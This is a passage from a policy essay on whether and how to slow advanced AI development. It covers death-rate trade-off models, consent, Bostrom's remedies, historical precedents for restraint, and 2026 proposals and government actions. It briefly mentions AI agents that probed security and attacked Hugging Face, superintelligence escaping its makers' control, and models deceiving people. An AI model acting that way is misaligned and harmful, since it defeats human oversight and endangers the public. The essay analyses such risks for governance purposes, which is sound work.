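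Bostrom agrees that earlier medical progress would make a longer wait reasonable. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, without AGI, they could then wait 50 years for safer AI at a risk of death no greater than they now face in less than ten. The effect is usually smaller in his fuller models, partly because he discounts the future and assumes that safety research eventually slows down. He also doubts that systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments need to go through trials and then reach billions of people.

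### Consent

A heart patient can decide whether to have an operation, but a few developers and governments would be deciding about superintelligence for 8.3 billion people, many of them young and healthy. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician, writes in *full speed ahead* that his chance of living to 65 depends partly on Amodei's decisions, and he calls the case for rushing ahead "abhorrent".

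One answer is that nobody has asked the sick to consent to a delay either. Any decision will lead to some deaths that a different one would have prevented, and requiring everyone's agreement would make it impossible to choose. This is true, but many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. A developer who launches a fatal system kills people who would otherwise have lived, while a developer who waits fails to save people from diseases they already have. Bostrom and Jones count both kinds of death equally.

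People's interests also conflict. By a simple break-even calculation, a healthy 20-year-old, who has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying this year, should want a year's delay if it lowers the risk of AI catastrophe by more than 0.07 percentage points. For someone with a 10 percent chance of dying this year, the threshold is 10 points. Bostrom thinks that prioritizing the worst off favors an earlier launch, because old, sick or poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, though he adds that they may also care about their grandchildren.

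Wealth divides people in a similar way. In Jones's first model with γ at 2, an American with average consumption would use AI if its yearly risk were below 1.7 percent. The limit would be 4 percent for someone with half as much to spend and 0.8 percent for someone with twice as much, yet everyone would face the same risk. The poor might reasonably accept more risk than the rich, but that doesn't entitle a wealthy developer to accept it for them. A public decision could not get everyone's consent, but it would at least give them a say, and Amodei himself says that society must have a say in how people use AI.

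### What is lost for good

Later generations could still enjoy the benefits of AI if it arrived ten years late, but nobody could if it caused extinction. Supporters of building AI quickly reply that anyone who dies during the delay loses those benefits for good, and 174,000 people die every day. This reply is strong if only people alive today count, but much weaker if future people count too, since extinction would prevent them from ever living.

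Bostrom found in 2003 that, if future people count as much as present ones, even a very long delay could be worth accepting to lower the risk of extinction. He deliberately left this view out of his 2026 models. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same risk. He notes that many people feel the two are not equivalent, partly because if only 10 percent died, the survivors could rebuild and have children.

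Jones found a case in which caring more about the future makes people accept more risk. With γ at 2 and infinite wealth, giving future people more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate. It rises because all later generations would live longer and, since birth rates stay the same in the model, there would also be more people. However, this result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If people could build it safely 20 years later, nearly all of those future generations would still live longer.

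Bostrom worries that a temporary delay might become permanent. The people in power may usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they might always prefer to wait a little longer. When the agreed date arrived, a new group would have its own reasons to extend the delay. The loss from a permanent ban could be enormous, but people could still reverse it.

### Access to medicine

Discovering a treatment doesn't guarantee that patients will get it. According to INED, about 42 of every 1,000 babies born in Africa die before their first birthday, compared with about 3 in Europe. If babies everywhere died at the European rate, about three million fewer would die each year. This would require no new medical discoveries. Much of the reduction would come from better nutrition, clean water, clinics and existing medicines.

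But these three million deaths are only about 5 percent of the yearly total, and no country knows how to prevent most deaths in old age. AI could also improve access by making treatments cheaper and poor countries richer. Amodei hopes that it will reduce global inequality but thinks that distributing the benefits fairly will take deliberate effort. If governments and companies don't make that effort, many people could face the risk of extinction without getting the cures.

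Delaying AI can do just as much harm when its benefits spread slowly. If a cure takes ten years to reach everyone after AI arrives, and AI arrives a year late, the cure reaches everyone a year late. The total harm is the same as if everyone could get the cure immediately, although different people suffer it. The harm is smaller only if some patients would never have got the cure, or if people use the extra year to build the clinics and run the trials that would otherwise have held it up.

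### A mistake without a race

Rivalry and the wish to save lives can both be reasons to keep building advanced AI, but an agreement by every country to stop would remove only the rivalry. A world government with no enemies or shareholders would still have to consider 63.6 million deaths a year.

Such a government could do what rival developers can't and wait for as long as the extra safety was worth the lives lost. It would be less likely to take a risk that it knew was too high. But it could still make a Type-0 mistake by going ahead because it honestly believed the benefits outweighed the danger. If it used Bostrom's first timing model, believed the risk was 5 percent and expected safety research to reduce it by 10 percent a year, it would launch at once. If the true risk were 50 percent, the optimal wait under the same model would have been more than nine years.

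The more benefit the government expected from AI, the more risk it would accept, so a united world could judge the danger correctly and still go wrong by being too hopeful about medicine. In Bostrom's choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, an official who correctly put the risk at 50 percent would still go ahead, because the promised lives are so long. But if AI could in fact add only 20 years to each life, the acceptable risk would be 33 percent, and going ahead would be a disastrous mistake.

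## What could lower the pressure to continue

Whether advanced AI ends in catastrophe depends partly on which extraordinary precautions people can take. Bostrom lists four general ways to keep a black ball from causing devastation: restricting technological development, changing what people and states want, making preventive policing extremely effective, and building global governance strong enough to settle disputes over vital interests. The last three would each remove a defining feature of the semi-anarchic default condition.

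### Giving up some technologies and speeding up others

Bostrom thinks it is hopeless to try to stop technological development in general. He counts scientific ideas and ways of organizing people as technology, so a complete halt would require nearly everyone in the world to stop inventing. He also thinks a successful halt would itself be an existential catastrophe, because the stagnation would be permanent.

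Giving up a particular technology is more reasonable. Bostrom's example is laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. It might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant also weakens one of the main barriers to building a bomb.

People may also be able to change the order in which inventions arrive. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He would discourage work on bioweapons, for example, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Suppose a new technology carries a 1 percent risk of disaster each month until a defense exists. If the defense arrives two years after the technology, the total risk is 21 percent. If people delay the technology by a year and finish the defense six months sooner, the gap shrinks to six months and the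 risk to 6 percent. The principle helps much less when an adequate defense is impossible or far harder to develop than the weapon.

It is also hard to apply to AI, because the same work can be both protective and dangerous. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety research, but Nielsen thinks it helped start the current AI race.

Nielsen also points out that a company that makes AI safer for everybody earns only a small part of the benefit, so markets supply too little safety. Economists usually recommend taxing harm to others, and Nielsen suggests considering an "AI danger tax". In the two-developer game with D at 100, a tax of more than 32 on rushing would make both developers careful, just as a large enough loss of customers would. In principle, the tax should equal the extra risk multiplied by the harm to outsiders. People disagree about the risk from AI,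 but a government wouldn't need an exact figure. Rushing adds at least 8 percentage points of risk in the game, so the tax would exceed 32 if outsiders stood to lose more than 400, four times the prize. Deciding what counts as rushing would be harder, because regulators can't measure recklessness the way they measure carbon emissions.

### Which remedy fits which danger

The table shows how well each remedy works against each type of vulnerability. Most entries follow Bostrom, and the Type-0 entries are based mainly on the definition of that type.

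| Remedy | Type-0: hidden risk | Type-1: a few ill-intentioned people | Type-2a: a few powerful rivals | Type-2b: many small harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the danger and speed up protection | Gives time to find the flaw | Gives time to build defenses | Works if rivals slow down too | Can supply a harmless substitute |
| Change motives | Little help | Little help | Could help a lot | Little help |
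| Preventive policing | Little help | Often essential | Little help, and may make rivalry worse | Sometimes needed |
| Global governance | Can't correct a mistake everyone shares | Needed if some states won't police | Main remedy | Main remedy |

Changing motives is most promising when only a few people or states matter. Bostrom says the safe first strike would be far less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. When the harm comes from billions of people, even a large change in motives may achieve little. Suppose most people will do something slightly harmful if it saves them 1 percent of their income, and a moral campaign raises that figure to 2 percent. The campaign prevents disaster only if the actual saving is between 1 and 2 percent.

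Few companies and governments can build the most advanced AI, so persuading their leaders could matter a great deal. But leaders who want to be careful also need some assurance that their rivals will be careful too, as the middle range of the two-developer game shows. Global governance could provide it by banning the dangerous step and checking that everyone complies. It would help much less with a hidden risk, because a world authority could make the same mistake as anyone else, and nobody outside its control would be left to object.

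### The dangers of surveillance and world government

Bostrom illustrates extreme preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers respond to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP.

Such a system could help a tyrant crush every rebellion. Even a government that used it scrupulously would leave it to successors who might not. A world government has a similar weakness. If a destructive ideology captured it, no independent country would be left to show that another way of living was better. Bostrom accepts these objections and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them.

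Whether strong policing and governance are worth having depends on how likely it is that the world is vulnerable and how much these measures would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Suppose that in a vulnerable world they would lower the chance of devastation from 95 to 5 percent. If there is a 20 percent chance that the world is vulnerable, they lower the overall risk of devastation by 18 percentage points. Assuming that tyranny would be as bad as devastation, they are worth having if they add less than 18 points to the risk of permanent tyranny. If the chance that the world is vulnerable is only 2 percent, the limit falls to 1.8 points.

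Bostrom argues against waiting until a specific danger is obvious, because a surveillance system takes years to build and an international agreement can take decades, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. He also thinks that a system designed in calm times, with several independent bodies that must each consent to its use, might prevent a worse one built in a panic. That is possible, but it is a weak reason to build the capacity for total surveillance against a danger nobody has identified.

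For AI, people may be able to avoid most of this. Training the most advanced models currently takes thousands of specialized chips and a small number of experts, so inspectors could monitor data centers instead of everyone's home. Monitoring data centers would no longer be enough if dangerous AI became easy to build on ordinary computers.

### Times when people held back

Scientists and governments have shown restraint before, under varied conditions. Skeptics say it is unrealistic when so much money and power are at stake. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin explains why the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

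In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from tumor viruses might escape and spread. The moratorium seems to have held, although nobody inspected laboratories. Few people could do the experiments, and they largely knew each other. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the laboratories it funded, and relaxed them later as the feared accidents did not occur.

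These biologists gave up little by holding back. They lost some months of work, the biotechnology industry barely existed, and by acting first they could hope to avoid stricter laws. AI companies would lose far more by stopping. They also have less reason to trust containment, because AI agents, unlike bacteria, can look for flaws in security, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

The scientists who decided against making mirror bacteria also gave up little money. In December 2024, 38 researchers published a warning in *Science*, recommending that nobody make such organisms and that funders not pay for the work. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. No inspectors enforce the recommendation, so it depends on funders and the few laboratories with the necessary skills. So far nobody is known to have made a mirror bacterium. Giving up AI would be harder because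 more money is at stake.

Bostrom is generally unimpressed by scientists' attempts to censor themselves. When some tried to restrict publication of avian flu research, the controversy drew more attention to the results. But he admits that the most successful attempts might leave no public record.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that restraint can also work in a profitable industry. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could expect to sell the substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Governments report their own production, but scientists can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC, which they later traced largely to eastern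 China. The emissions then fell. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and the world has phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls.

Bostrom cites the Montreal Protocol as a success, in contrast to efforts against global warming. AI is more like global warming in one respect, since the most capable general systems have no equally profitable substitute. Training also leaves no trace in the atmosphere, although large data centers are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. The protocol came 13 years after chemists first identified the danger, which is fast for diplomacy but slow compared with AI development.

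Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent for rivalry between great powers. The United States and the Soviet Union both feared war and wanted to save money, but each insisted on keeping enough weapons to deter the other. Each could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and inspectors watched them eliminate nearly 2,700 missiles under a 1987 treaty. The world's arsenal has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom still considers this a limited success because decades of effort have not removed the threat of nuclear war, even though getting rid of most of the weapons could also have saved more than $10 trillion. The record is worse where nobody could check compliance. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge bioweapons program.

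An AI agreement would need much more reliable verification than the missile treaties did. A superpower gained little by hiding a few missiles, because the other side could still retaliate, but a country that hid one successful superintelligence project might gain everything, or lose control and endanger everyone. An AI agreement's one advantage over those treaties would be that leaders would have less reason to cheat if they believed superintelligence would probably escape its makers' control.

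### Amodei's plan for pacing

In a September essay, Amodei proposes three steps to slow AI development without stopping it. Every leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support because some of these agreements are legally difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

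The evaluators are supposed to make the rest of the plan verifiable. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, and report incidents. In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and testing. Under those principles, the government could block a model's release, or even a company's internal use of it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

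He also proposed a speed limit on self-improvement. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Evaluators inside the company could check which models its researchers and agents were using. They would also need a way to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable.

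Amodei responds to the fear of being overtaken by proposing that the US keep export controls on China and slow down only as much as its lead allows. According to Betz, Amodei warns against unilateral American delays. His plan is easier to start because the early steps do not depend on China, but staying within the lead limits how much time it can gain.

He thinks the time would have been nearly useless in 2023, when some people called for a pause. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people well, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models give researchers much more to learn from. This is a good argument for spending extra time late, provided people can recognize the last safe moment to slow down.

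### A pause and an international deal

Lifland and the AI Futures Project would slow down sooner. They want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to convince China that it is serious about slowing down. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind, while trying to slow China down.

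A pause of this kind would cover experiments and improvements to existing models, not just the large training runs that Anthropic delayed. To slow the pace, Lifland favors capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. He finds this more promising than holding back each model until its developer shows that it is safe enough. Given the state of the science, people will inevitably dispute judgments about safety, whereas inspectors can measure computing power.

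China might believe the signal because a pause would put the American lead at risk. If the United States were six months ahead and stopped for three, it could lose half its lead before learning whether China would agree. The fallback of resuming development limits that loss but also weakens the offer, since Chinese leaders would know that the United States might use it. To make the offer attractive, the United States would have to show that it would keep to an agreement if China did.

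### A treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) sets out the kind of deal Lifland has in mind. The agreement would halt progress toward superintelligence for as long as safety requires, possibly decades. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

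In the 2025 draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that aims to include every country. The draft bans using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a model, and developers need approval and monitoring only above 10^22. By the draft's estimates, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took about five times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

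To check compliance, governments would first find the world's existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and informants. They would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies can make them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a facility open to inspectors.

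The limit is so low because the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 chips need about two years to train a model that takes 10^24 operations. After three more years of progress at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in less than a month. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of such progress by itself.

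For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or undermines verification. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because an idea for a better algorithm is easier to hide than a data center, which needs land and power.

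The treaty is meant to stop everyone, so that those who pause need not fear being overtaken. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would deny chips to countries that stayed out and could impose sanctions on violators. If those failed, members could use other means to disrupt a project, which might lead to war.

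Keeping existing chips makes the treaty more acceptable but easier to break. A country that openly withdrew could start training quickly, whereas rebuilding the industry from nothing might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues also admit that the treaty would give up some benefits of AI and America's technological lead, and that inspections might leak secrets.

They concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. But they argue that racing to build superintelligence is a greater threat to freedom, since an aligned one might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This argument supports the treaty if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without it. If superintelligence is far off, the treaty's restrictions could do more harm to freedom than the danger they prevent.

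Part of the design may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted to halt progress before AI could automate much of AI research, because after that, restricting training wouldn't be enough. Governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would require more intrusive inspections. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is close to that point or may already have passed it.

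The choice between these proposals depends heavily on how long safety work will take. Domestic limits could provide some of the year or two that Amodei hopes for, but not the decades that Scher and colleagues think the work might take.

### What governments have done

None of these proposals is in force. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that leaders of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The "super intelligence" in its name includes ordinary AI, because Trump signed an order the same day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

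The accord calls for internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by company boards. Amodei says it encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But it is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Audits could make pacing easier to verify later. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* also reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. But by itself, the accord does little to remove a company's incentive to race.

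Congress is considering stronger options. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give the government these powers but would not set binding federal safety standards for developers to meet.
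- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Approval before release protects customers, but a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's plan because it could limit this internal use. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the recent rate, the best models' efficiency in designing AI experiments would double six times in that period.

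The White House has also taken steps to set up the incident hotline with China that it announced during Xi Jinping's state visit in September. A hotline can keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds or let either inspect the other's data centers. Within days of the visit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

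Scher and colleagues would begin with measures about as modest as this one, to build confidence before any country accepts limits. Cold War arms control followed a similar course. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their own hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. They did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.
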